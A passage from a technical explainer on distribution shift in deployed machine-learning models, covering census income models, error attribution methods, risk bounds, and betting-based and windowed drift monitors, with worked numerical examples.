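The old labels are therefore least useful for the shifts that are easiest to detect. Shifts in several inputs at once have the same effect. If ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the squared shifts add up to 2.5, and the effective sample size falls to 8% of the original.

A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is sound. If hard cases were 0.1% of the old population, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 1,000, but the estimate leaves out the hard cases, which are half the new population. One warning sign is that the weights average only 0.5, when they should average about 1.

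### Are the losses between states covariate shift?

On the available evidence, input shift mostly does not explain the change in accuracy between states. Cao's error forecasts give a first hint of this, because they would match the actual errors if P(Y | X) were the same everywhere and the forecasts were accurate. From California to South Dakota, the predicted error rises by 1.6 points, while the actual error rises by 10.6. For DC, the predicted error stays the same, while the actual error falls. However, a logistic regression trained in California also has to extrapolate to other states, which may account for part of the gap.

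Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more careful way to split a loss, which uses a modest number of labels from the new place. P(Y | X) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. They therefore define a shared population, with frequencies proportional to p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both p and q are. The change in risk is then the sum of three steps:

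1. Keep the old P(Y | X) and move from the old inputs to the shared ones. This part is large if the new place has more of the cases that were already hard.
2. Stay with the shared inputs and switch from the old P(Y | X) to the new one.
3. Keep the new P(Y | X) and move from the shared inputs to the new ones. This part is large if the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in training.

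The weights here also come from a classifier that separates old records from new ones, but they are bounded because the weight on an old record is proportional to q/(p + q), which is never more than 1. A different repair may also help with each step: reweighting the training data for the first, new labels or new input variables for the second, and labels from the unfamiliar group for the third.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to five tabular data sets, from the US census and traffic records, in a testbed called WhyShift. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods with accuracy losses of more than eight points. In 87.2% of these pairs, the change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half the loss. Its share was 89% for the income task moved from California to Puerto Rico. It accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point loss in the one shift over time that they plotted, a public health insurance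 task moved from 2010 to 2017. Because they selected pairs with large losses, the finding may not hold for small ones.

The team also applied a Californian income model to South Dakota. Accuracy fell substantially, as it did in Puerto Rico, which they attributed to differences in the economy, job markets and cost of living. For example, a nurse of a given age and education may earn more than $50,000 in California but less in South Dakota. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) found the same pattern with a different model, which predicts income in dollars from 17 inputs. That model was trained on Californians and overestimated mean income by 28.6% in Alabama, 23.2% in Oregon, 14.0% in Texas and 8.0% in Massachusetts.

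Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause of changed P(Y | X) in tabular data. If the local wage level were an input, the move to South Dakota would shift that input, and P(Y | X) might stay the same. An added variable helps when it varies within the training data, but the state wage level has a single value in California, so a model trained only there would be extrapolating. Without such a variable, an operator can collect new labels where P(Y | X) has changed most. For Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found large changes among college-educated people in management, business and educational jobs.

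The percentages also depend on the convention used to divide the increase in error. Suppose the mix of easy and hard cases moves from 80/20 to 50/50, while the error stays at 5% on easy cases and rises from 30% to 40% on hard ones. The overall error then rises from 10% to 22.5%. Here are four defensible ways to divide the 12.5-point increase.

| Method | Due to inputs | Due to P(Y given X) | Share of P(Y given X) |
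|---|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 7.5 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Change P(Y given X) first | 10.5 | 2.0 | 16% |
| Average the two orders | 9.0 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Use the shared population | 9.3 | 3.2 | 25% |

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the inputs first, then searches for subgroups whose losses the overall average hides. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that the result depends on the order of the changes and averages over the possible orders. A share of 89% would probably still be the larger share under a different method, but one near 50% might not.

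Later work supports the main finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised 2025), the expanded WhyShift study, covers eight data sets and 172 pairs, and still finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind. In the same study, algorithms designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) analyzes 7,650 pairs from three tabular data sets and also finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common, whereas in image data changes in the inputs dominate.

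### How much models lose over time and place

Benchmarks give rough estimates of these losses. Wild-Time (2022) trains models on earlier data and tests them on later data. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) cites a loss of roughly 20% on a Wild-Time task that classifies research papers. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with its own shift.

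Holzinger and Colletti trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on every later period. One task was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which pick out local visual detail, started near 92.8% accuracy and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small non-convolutional network lost 7.1 points, but it started at 69.3%. Its smaller loss is no reason to prefer it, because the convolutional networks still averaged about 79% on future years, although their lead disappears for the most distant years.

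Accuracy can fall because the new data is harder to classify, not only because the model is out of date. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) note that later yearbook portraits are harder for any model, so they divide the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the later period. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 72%, and a newly trained model would reach 80%. Then 15 of the 23 lost points come from harder data, and retraining could recover only the other eight. On satellite images, one model kept at least 60% of the newly trained model's accuracy for 5.1 years on average, but the 60% threshold is lenient and the test window was only six years long.

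Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift tasks. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 on shifted data, although their breakdown by type of pretraining also includes a few small gains. Pretraining on real data raised AUC but did not reduce the drop. AUC can miss errors that matter to an operator, because a model that overestimates everyone's income by a quarter may still rank people correctly.

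*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models also do better on text from years close to their training data, and that their performance drops more on later text than on earlier text. TabReD, a benchmark from Yandex Research, splits eight industrial data sets by date. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that, in these data sets, records with similar inputs can come to have different labels, so concept shift accounts for part of the loss there too.

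### What bounds on the damage deliver

An operator without new labels might settle for a guarantee that the error can't have risen by more than some amount. Under covariate shift, with a loss between 0 and 1, a simple one exists:

|R_new − R_old| ≤ ½ · Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

The right-hand side is the share of the population that must change type. For the move from 80/20 to 50/50 it is 0.3, so the error could rise by up to 30 points. The actual rise is 7.5 points. As a rough illustration, if we treat Cao's six numbers as normally distributed and shift their mean by the reported scores, the bound is about 27 points for South Dakota and 30 for DC. This is too loose to be useful, and it allows a larger rise in error for DC, where the model improved. The bound also assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed, which the income data appear to violate.

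*TRACE* (2026) bounds a different quantity, the change in risk on the original data when an operator replaces a model with one trained on shifted data. The bound adds penalties for the size of the shift, the difference between the two models and how well each generalizes. In the paper's experiments, the resulting score ranks replacements well by how much the risk changes. This ranking can help an operator decide which replacements to hold back, but it does not estimate the error itself.

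Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, considers inputs that move continuously while the model stays fixed. The Jacobian J describes how fast the model's score changes as each input changes, and the velocity v how fast the inputs are moving. Their product is the rate at which drift changes the score. Over a period of length T, the bound is

variance of the risk over time ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫ E‖J·v‖² dt

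where β limits how strongly a change in score can change the loss. The proof has two steps. A quantity that changes slowly can't vary much over a fixed period, and the risk can change no faster than β times the score does.

Suppose β = 1, T is one year, and drift moves the score by 0.2 over the year at a steady rate. The bound then limits the standard deviation of the risk to 0.2/π, or 0.064. A risk that rises steadily by 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.058, so the inequality is nearly tight. But the bound limits only how much the risk fluctuates, not how high it is. A risk that falls steadily by 0.2 has the same standard deviation as one that rises by 0.2, and if a model is wrong 40% of the time all year, its risk has a standard deviation of zero.

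It also rests on an assumption that, as Landers states, does not follow from covariate shift. Suppose a model gives everyone over 60 the same score, while the true chance of a high income keeps falling with age. As the population gets older, the score does not change and J·v is zero, but the risk can still change. Landers adds a remainder term for this effect, but calculating it requires labels because it depends on how P(Y | X) varies with the inputs. The theorem does not cover concept shift.

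The bound has been more useful for training than for certifying a deployed model. Landers penalizes sensitivity in the directions in which past inputs drifted, and penalizes it more weakly in all others. On ten successive batches from a 128-dimensional gas sensor array, using both penalties gave a lower and less variable loss than penalizing the drift directions alone in all ten matched runs.

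## An image classifier with corrupted inputs: monitoring without labels

Cao could count the income model's errors because the census records what people earn. The operator of a deployed image classifier usually has no correct labels to check against, but still has a measure of how uncertain the classifier was about each photograph. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues measured how quickly a monitor can detect damaged photographs from that uncertainty alone.

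### Clean photographs, then corrupted ones

The classifier is ViT-B/16, a pretrained image model. It gives a probability p_k to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The monitor receives only the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

The entropy is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and 6.9 when it spreads it evenly over all 1,000.

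The team split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 12,500 clean ones and 37,500 that they used only in corrupted form. The corrupted versions come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that damages photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. The team used the most severe level. Each run had three parts:

1. Between 100 and 4,000 clean images supplied the reference entropies.
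2. Between 0 and 8,000 further clean images passed through the monitor.
3. Up to 2,000 images followed, all with the same kind of corruption.

The 15 corruptions and ten random orderings of the images gave 150 runs for each combination of sizes. The team reported the median detection delay, counted in corrupted images, over runs without a false alarm, and treated a missed change as an infinite delay. A sudden switch to the worst corruption is easy to detect, so milder or more gradual corruption would normally take longer.

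### Betting on the rank of each new score

The monitor uses a method called testing by betting. The gambler from the CUSUM calculation returns, but this time with a single dollar that has to last forever. For each new image:

1. The gambler chooses a stake s between −2 and 2, using only earlier images. A positive stake is a bet that the next entropy will be high.
2. The monitor computes the rank p, the share of reference entropies that lie below the new one.
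3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + s · (p − 0.5).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues set α to 5%, so the alarm comes at 20 dollars.

If nothing has changed and the ranks are exact, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake. After a corruption that raises the entropy, most ranks are above 0.5 and a positive stake makes money. Here are four made-up bets with a stake of 1:

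| Image | Rank p | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.19 |

At this average rate of growth, the wealth would pass 20 dollars at the sixteenth image.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that fair or unfavourable bets rarely make anyone rich. For a gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt, Ville's inequality is

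P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 20 dollars. The bets leave their average wealth at one dollar or less. If more than one gambler in 20 reached 20 dollars, those gamblers alone would bring the average above one dollar. The bound covers the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so it gives the monitor anytime false-alarm control. The operator can check the wealth after every image, for years, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

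### Which scores to rank against

The first monitors of this kind, called conformal test martingales, date from 2003. A martingale is the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. *Retrain or not retrain*, a 2021 paper by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, proposed using them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. These monitors rank each new score among all the scores so far, including those that arrived during monitoring. If the order of the data carries no information, the ranks are exactly uniform and independent, so Ville's inequality applies without further correction.

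The drawback is test-time contamination. After a change, the corrupted scores enter the pool, and later corrupted scores look normal beside them. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) writes the rank of the ℓ-th score after the change as

p = (T · F + V) / (T + ℓ)

where T is the number of scores from before the change, F is the share of them below the new score, and V, which is between 0 and ℓ, is the contribution of the scores since the change. Suppose there are 1,000 clean scores and every corrupted score is higher than all of them. The first corrupted score ranks near 1. By the 1,000th, the average rank is (1,000 + 500)/2,000 = 0.75, and by the 9,000th it is 0.55. The gambler is left with almost nothing to bet on, although every new image is still corrupted.

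Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, avoid contamination by comparing every new score with the same fixed reference set. But a fixed set can cause false alarms. A sample of 1,000 images might by chance be slightly easier than average, so that new clean images have an average rank of 0.51 instead of 0.50, an ordinary error for a sample of that size. A gambler who learned to stake 0.12 on high ranks would then turn one dollar into 20 after about 5,000 clean images, and the monitor would raise a false alarm.

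Their remedy is to charge for every bet. With probability 1 − δ, the ranks from n reference scores are all within

ε = √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the ranks that unlimited reference data would give. The method subtracts ε times the size of the stake from each multiplier, so the gambler profits only from deviations too large to be an accident of the reference sample. With δ = 5%, the charge per unit staked is 0.043 for 1,000 reference images and 0.136 for 100. It would have cut the wealth after the four bets above from 2.19 to 1.89 dollars.

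The 5% false-alarm limit now holds only for the 95% of reference sets for which the bound is true. Across all reference sets, the guaranteed limit is 9.75%. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) remove both the charge and the extra risk by calculating how the ranks depend on one another. With three reference scores, a new score can fall into any of four gaps, each with probability 1/4. If the first new score falls into the top gap, the second has a 2/5 chance of falling there too and a 1/5 chance of falling into each of the others. Bets at those odds are exactly fair, so the overall limit is 5%. In simulations, this method reached an 80% detection rate sooner in every setting that Shaer and colleagues had used.

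### Why a long quiet period slows detection

Betting also loses money while the images are clean. Suppose a gambler has 1,000 reference images and always stakes 0.1 on high ranks. The gambler loses an average of 0.43% of their wealth on each clean image, so after 8,000 of them less than a trillionth of a dollar is left. If corrupted images then have an average rank of 0.8, each adds about 2.6%, and the gambler needs at least 1,340 of them to get back to one dollar. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed stake, the expected delay grows at least in proportion to the length of the clean period before the shift.

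Shaer and colleagues limit this loss by adjusting the stake after every image and setting it to zero when it is small, so lost wealth explains little of their method's delay. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with normally distributed scores, the median gambler under each method still had between 37 cents and a dollar when the change came. Most of the delay comes from raising the stake, because the learning rule makes smaller adjustments as it processes more data. After thousands of clean images, each corrupted one barely moves the stake away from zero.

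Contamination can't be the main cause either. With 9,000 clean scores in a growing pool, 264 corrupted ones make little difference, and scores above all the clean ones would still have an average rank of about 0.99.

The new method instead divides the dollar among many gamblers, one for each image at which the change might begin. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until that image, so they lose nothing while waiting. They then spread the money over all possible stakes, and most of it ends up with the stakes that do well. The operator therefore has no learning rate, minimum stake or warm-up period to tune.

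### How fast the monitors were

These are the median delays, measured in images, with 1,000 reference images. The new method and Shaer and colleagues' method use a fixed reference set.

| Clean images before the change | New method | Shaer and colleagues | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

After 8,000 clean images, the new method needed 51 corrupted images to detect the corruption, against 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. This cuts the delay from about fifteen minutes to three at 1,000 predictions an hour, or from about twelve days to two and a half at 20 predictions a day. The new method detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images, while the two older methods detected none.

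The first row exaggerates the new method's advantage, because the older methods place no bets on their first 50 or so images, and in that row those images were already corrupted. After 125 clean images, the method of Shaer and colleagues was slightly faster than the new method, taking 28 images against 33. The delay also depended on the type of corruption. After 8,000 clean images, the new method's median delay was 31 images for weather effects and 130.5 for what the benchmark calls digital corruptions.

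A small reference set hurts the new method more than it hurts the growing pool. With only 100 reference images and 8,000 clean ones, the new method had a median delay of 114.5 images but missed 8% of the changes within the 2,000 corrupted images. The growing pool had a longer median delay, 250.5 images, but missed none. The new method had particular trouble with brightness changes because they moved the average rank by less than its charge of 0.136. The growing pool has no such charge, and it keeps adding clean images to its reference data.

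The new method raised one false alarm on 300 separate streams of 8,500 to 12,400 clean images each, so its speed did not come from extra false alarms. The method of Shaer and colleagues raised none, and the growing pool raised false alarms on 1% to 3% of streams.

Memory use may limit the new method in practice. Processing 12,000 images took only 43 seconds but used 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and the team estimates that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 images in one run. A system making 1,000 predictions an hour would reach that limit in about 20 hours. The operator could then restart the monitor, but each restart with a new dollar to bet adds a further false-alarm risk of up to 5%, unless the operator sets a stricter limit for each run.

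### Why anytime control costs a logarithm

The new method's delay still grows with the quiet period, though slowly. The gamblers' shares must add up to one dollar, and there are infinitely many possible starting images, so late starters get very little. The gambler who starts at image 126 receives about 1/4,300 of a dollar, and the one who starts at image 8,001 about a millionth. To reach 20 dollars alone, the first must multiply their share by about 86,000 and the second by about 19 million. Wealth grows by multiplication, so the time needed depends on the logarithms of those numbers, 11.4 and 16.7. The second logarithm is 47% larger than the first. In the experiment, the median delay was 53% longer when the change came at image 8,001 than at image 126, 50.5 images compared with 33.

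No cleverer division of the dollar can remove this growth. Liu and colleagues proved that it affects every detector with anytime control, even one that knows the distributions before and after the change. Divide the images between number t and number 2t into m equal windows. The chances of a false alarm in the separate windows can add up to no more than α, so in at least one window the chance is α/m or less. To raise an alarm there, the detector needs evidence of about log(m/α). The number of windows grows almost in proportion to t, so for some change points the expected delay must be at least of the order of

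log(t/α) / KL divergence

A limit on the average run length has no such effect, because CUSUM can start accumulating evidence afresh whenever the change comes, so its threshold never has to rise. But a monitor with an average run length of 10,000 has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm during 8,000 clean images, by the exponential approximation given earlier. An operator who investigates each alarm and resets the monitor may still prefer the constant delay.

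### WATCH: alarms only for shifts that reweighting cannot explain

All these monitors respond to any lasting change in the ranks, even a benign one. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid unnecessary alarms. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If more patients are young adults, the model should still predict well, because its training data included many of them and their risk is easier to predict. An alarm is justified if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

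WATCH runs two betting monitors in parallel. One uses only the inputs, while the other needs labels because it ranks the model's errors, such as the gap between prediction and outcome. When the input monitor detects a shift, WATCH estimates the importance weights described for the income model and ranks each new error against the reweighted old errors.

Suppose the mix of easy and hard cases moves from 80/20 to 50/50, and a new error is larger than 95% of the old errors on easy cases and 40% of those on hard ones. Its ordinary rank is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, which looks suspicious. Its reweighted rank is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. If only the mix has changed, the reweighted ranks average 0.5 and the gambler has no expected profit.

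An alarm from the error monitor therefore means that P(Y | X) has changed or that the weights are wrong, as they will be for inputs unlike any in the old data. WATCH diagnoses an extreme covariate shift if the input monitor has also detected a shift, and a concept shift otherwise. This diagnosis can fail when both happen at once.

In a test on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals then contained the true value more often than before, yet the standard monitor raised an alarm. Their method, WATCH, narrowed the intervals without raising an alarm. On small photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm when the change was slight and more than half the images were clean, but it did raise one when the change was most severe and 30% were clean.

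The reweighting had almost no effect on detection speed for concept shifts. On the medical data, the average delay was 116 observations with it and 115 without. Across three data sets, WATCH was three to five times as fast as betting directly on observed losses, at the same 1% limit on false alarms. Any wait for labels adds to these delays.

A shift that WATCH calls "mild" can still raise the error rate. With the income model's example rates, the move from 80/20 to 50/50 raises the error from 10% to 17.5%. If the weights are accurate, WATCH widens its prediction intervals and raises no alarm. That suits a user who acts on the intervals, but an operator with a fixed limit on the error rate would also need to monitor the error.

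The fifth version of the paper corrects its main theorem. Earlier versions left out a condition called bag sufficiency, which lets each new observation depend on which values came before but not on their order. Without it, each rank can be uniform on its own and still depend on earlier ranks, so the bets may not be fair. The team found the gap after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and the new version includes a counterexample with three observations. Prinster and colleagues report that the experiments and practical claims are unaffected, because the condition always holds under the covariate shift that WATCH tests for. But that kind of covariate shift assumes independent observations within each period. Video frames that each resemble the one before would violate bag sufficiency.

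### Windowed tests: time to fill and time to compute

Many monitoring tools use a simpler method. They wait for N new inputs, compare that window with the reference data in a two-sample test, and then start a new window. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton published an empirical study of such shift detection in 2019, *Failing Loudly*. Three kinds of test are common:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per input, such as the entropy. For every possible value, it compares the share of each sample that lies below it, and it uses the largest gap.
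- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can handle many dimensions at once. It uses a similarity function k to compare pairs of inputs, and calculates the average similarity within each sample minus the average similarity between them: MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).
- A classifier-based test trains a model to tell reference inputs from new ones. If that model labels 59 or more of 100 held-out inputs correctly, with equal numbers of each kind, chance is an unlikely explanation at the 5% level. Some of the window has to go into training it.

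The window length limits what a test can detect. With 1,000 reference scores and a 5% false-alarm rate per window, the KS test needs a gap of about 0.34 for a window of 16 and 0.18 for a window of 64. A change usually starts partway through a window. If a test detects the change in every fully shifted window of 64 but in none of the mixed ones, the average delay is 32 + 64 = 96 inputs. If a test with windows of 16 detects it in only 40% of the fully shifted ones, the average delay is 8 + 16/0.4 = 48 inputs. The shorter window gives a shorter delay here, but its test runs four times as often, so at 5% per window it raises four times as many false alarms.

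A windowed test can also have anytime control if the operator sets the k-th window's false-alarm rate to 5%/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to 5% over an endless series of windows. Here too there is a logarithmic penalty, because the test gets stricter with each window. After 8,000 inputs in windows of 64, the next test must use a rate of about three in a million, and the gap that the KS test needs rises from 0.18 to about 0.33.

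*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) separates the delay of a windowed test into the time to fill the window and the time to compute the result. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, as might happen when a drone flies over a new region. The accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. They then ran tests from the open-source libraries Alibi-Detect and NannyML on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

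The tests generally detected a larger share of shifted windows when the windows were longer. The Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles KS but adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest, did well even with 16 images, whereas NannyML's Hellinger distance needed far more. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and methods that used a graphics processor were faster still.

Almansour and Tonguz timed only the computation, because the time to fill a window depends on the application. For a drone that takes one photograph a second, a 64-image window takes just over a minute to fill, so saving a few milliseconds of computation makes no practical difference. At 1,000 images a second, the window fills in 64 milliseconds, and a slow test could become the bottleneck.

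Scoring each image on its own removes the wait for a window to fill. The six such methods tested took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but they were poor at telling new photographs from familiar ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new photographs, even the best method flagged 83% of the familiar ones. Because a single score provides little evidence, a monitor has to combine many of them, either in a window or by updating a gambler's wealth after each image.

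### Changed inputs are not increased error

Every method here except WATCH's error monitor tests only whether the inputs or scores have changed. The alarms in the ImageNet-C experiment are still useful because severe corruption usually makes classifiers less accurate.

Such monitors can miss serious harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran growing-pool monitors 50 times on a simulated label shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even when the shift came after a period of normal data, only a small fraction of the runs detected it. If some entropies rise while others fall, the average rank can stay at 0.5. Kuang and Xia found that the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never detected such symmetric changes within the period they studied. They propose a second bet on how far each rank lies from the middle, which detects a change in spread but still tests the scores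 rather than the error.

The size of the gambler's wealth doesn't measure harm either. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), a similar monitor's wealth stayed low on clean ImageNet photographs and reached as much as 10²⁰⁰ on corrupted ones. Any lasting shift that made wealth grow at the rate of the four example bets would bring it to 10²⁰⁰ after about 2,350 images, whether the classifier's error had doubled or stayed the same.

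## A model with few or no labels: detecting a rise in its error rate

To detect a rise in error rather than just a change in inputs, an operator normally needs true outcomes, or labels. If every prediction is labelled, the operator can detect a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20% in fewer than a hundred predictions. But labels often cost money, because a doctor has to read a scan or an investigator has to review a case. Labelling a random 1% of predictions makes the delay about a hundred times longer. Researchers have tried to avoid this longer delay by choosing more carefully when to label, or by estimating the missing labels.

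### Testing for harm with every label

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a harmful shift in three steps:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper bound U on the old risk from labelled test cases.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L on the average risk since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

L has to hold at every time simultaneously, so an ordinary confidence interval isn't enough. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but it holds under any kind of shift.

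Uncertainty about the old risk also adds to the delay. In the simulations, with 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of five points, L must exceed the measured old error by about 7.5 points. An operator can shrink the 2.5-point gap by labelling more cases before deployment.

The test does not raise an alarm for changes in the inputs that barely increase the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether each change increased the error rate by 10%. Only moving the digit within the frame, which hardly affects a person's ability to read it, consistently did so. For photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog increased the error rate that much.

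Because L tracks an average since the start, a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the error is 5% for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 20%. The average since the start passes 10% only 5,000 predictions after the jump. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any test does. The procedure then loses anytime false-alarm control and only limits the average run length.

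Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their monitor is another gambler who starts with one dollar. After t labels the wealth is the product

M_t = (1 + λ₁(loss₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ₂(loss₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λ_t(loss_t − ε))

where ε is the limit on the risk. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1/ε and depends only on earlier losses. While the risk stays at or below ε, no bet is favourable, so by Ville's inequality an alarm at 1/δ dollars has at most a probability δ of ever being false.

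Timans and colleagues tested the monitor on a program that flags unfamiliar images. The program received ordinary photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers, and the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 images. An error was either flagging a familiar image or missing an unfamiliar one. The limit was 10% for both the error rate and the false-alarm probability. They repeated the experiment 50 times for each of many flagging thresholds. In the table, "Too many false alarms" means the share of thresholds whose false-alarm rate exceeded 10%.

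| Monitor | Mean delay using all past losses | Too many false alarms | Mean delay using the last 50 losses | Too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of losses | 408 | 4% | 77 | 71% |
| Wealth, multiplied | 563 | 0% | 349 | 0% |
| Wealth, added up | 694 | 0% | 444 | 0% |
| Wealth with a variance correction | 807 | 0% | 833 | 0% |

The plain average of the last 50 losses appears to detect the rise more than four times as fast as the multiplied wealth, but it broke the false-alarm limit for most settings. The window helps the multiplied wealth because Timans and colleagues set the stake to zero whenever the average past loss is below ε. A gambler who averages over the whole history therefore doesn't start betting until that average has passed ε.

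When every image suddenly became unfamiliar, the multiplied wealth had a mean delay of 91 images, mostly because no monitor was allowed to raise an alarm during the first 100 images. With ten images per time step, the delay fell to 28 steps, but those steps used 280 labels.

### How many labels a given increase requires

Suppose the limit is 10%, the true error has risen to 14%, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest is λ = 0.44. Each mistake then multiplies the wealth by 0.14/0.10 = 1.4, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.86/0.90, or about 0.956. The average growth in log wealth per label is

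h = 0.14 · log(0.14/0.10) + 0.86 · log(0.86/0.90) ≈ 0.0080

This is the KL divergence between an error rate of 14% and one of 10%. To reach 20 dollars, the gambler needs a log wealth of log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 370 labels to first order. An operator who labels a random 1% of predictions collects 370 labels from about 37,000 predictions. This takes a day and a half at 1,000 predictions an hour, or five years at 20 a day.

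| True error (limit 10%) | Labels needed | Predictions if 1% are labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,550 | 555,000 |
| 14% | 370 | 37,000 |
| 20% | 67 | 6,700 |

These figures assume that the gambler knows the new error rate and still has one dollar when the error rises. A real monitor has to learn the stake and would usually take longer.

### The wait for the next label

Random labelling at a fixed rate wastes labels, because an operator could label every case once something looks wrong. Cao, whose census experiments supplied the error rates by state, calculated how much a monitor can gain by adjusting its labelling like this. The budget b in this analysis is the share of predictions that the monitor labels while the model is safe, and labelling after a change is unlimited.

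Some rules decide when to label only from the labels they already have. Cao proved that the worst-case delay of any such rule is, to first order, at least

log A / h + 1/b

Here h is the evidence per label, as in the example, and A limits the chance of a false alarm within m predictions to m/A.

The first term is the time it takes to collect the evidence when every case has a label, and the second is the wait for the next label. Over 100,000 safe predictions with a 1% label budget, a monitor requests about 1,000 labels, so the gaps between them average about 100 predictions. A rule for requesting labels can shorten some gaps only by lengthening others. If the error rate rises just after a request, the monitor can't begin to collect evidence until the gap ends, so the two times add.

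With h = 0.0080, A = 1,000,000 and b = 1%, the bound is 1,725 + 100 = 1,825 predictions. At b = 0.2% it is 2,225. With random labelling, detection would take about 172,500 predictions at b = 1% and 862,500 at b = 0.2%, because only a fraction b of predictions would provide evidence. In principle, a rule that speeds up its labelling at the right moment could avoid nearly all of the extra delay from labelling so few predictions.

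The bound depends on how the operator limits false alarms. Limiting only the average run length is not enough. Cao's counterexample, which resembles the coin-tossing detector described earlier, is a monitor that makes a random draw before starting. With probability b it labels everything and uses a stricter threshold, and otherwise it raises an alarm immediately. It meets the budget and the run-length limit on average, but if it is still running after the first prediction, it has every label and never waits for one. Nobody would deploy this monitor because it nearly always starts with a false alarm.

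Existing label-only rules are far slower than the bound. Those tested by Cao request labels in bursts. Each burst lasts while a running score of the evidence stays above zero, and then the rule pauses for a fixed number of cases. With a 1% budget, one rule for the commuting model labels about 15 safe cases on average and then skips 1,521. After the error has risen, a few correct predictions can still end a burst early and start another long pause.

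Cao simulated a rise in error from 7% to 14% with a 10% limit and A = 10,000,000. The fastest of 12 label-only rules took 4,692 predictions to detect the rise at a 1% budget and 20,601 at 0.2%. The added delay compared with labelling every prediction was 33 to 39 times 1/b. It is not known whether a better label-only rule could come close to the bound, so some of this delay may be avoidable.

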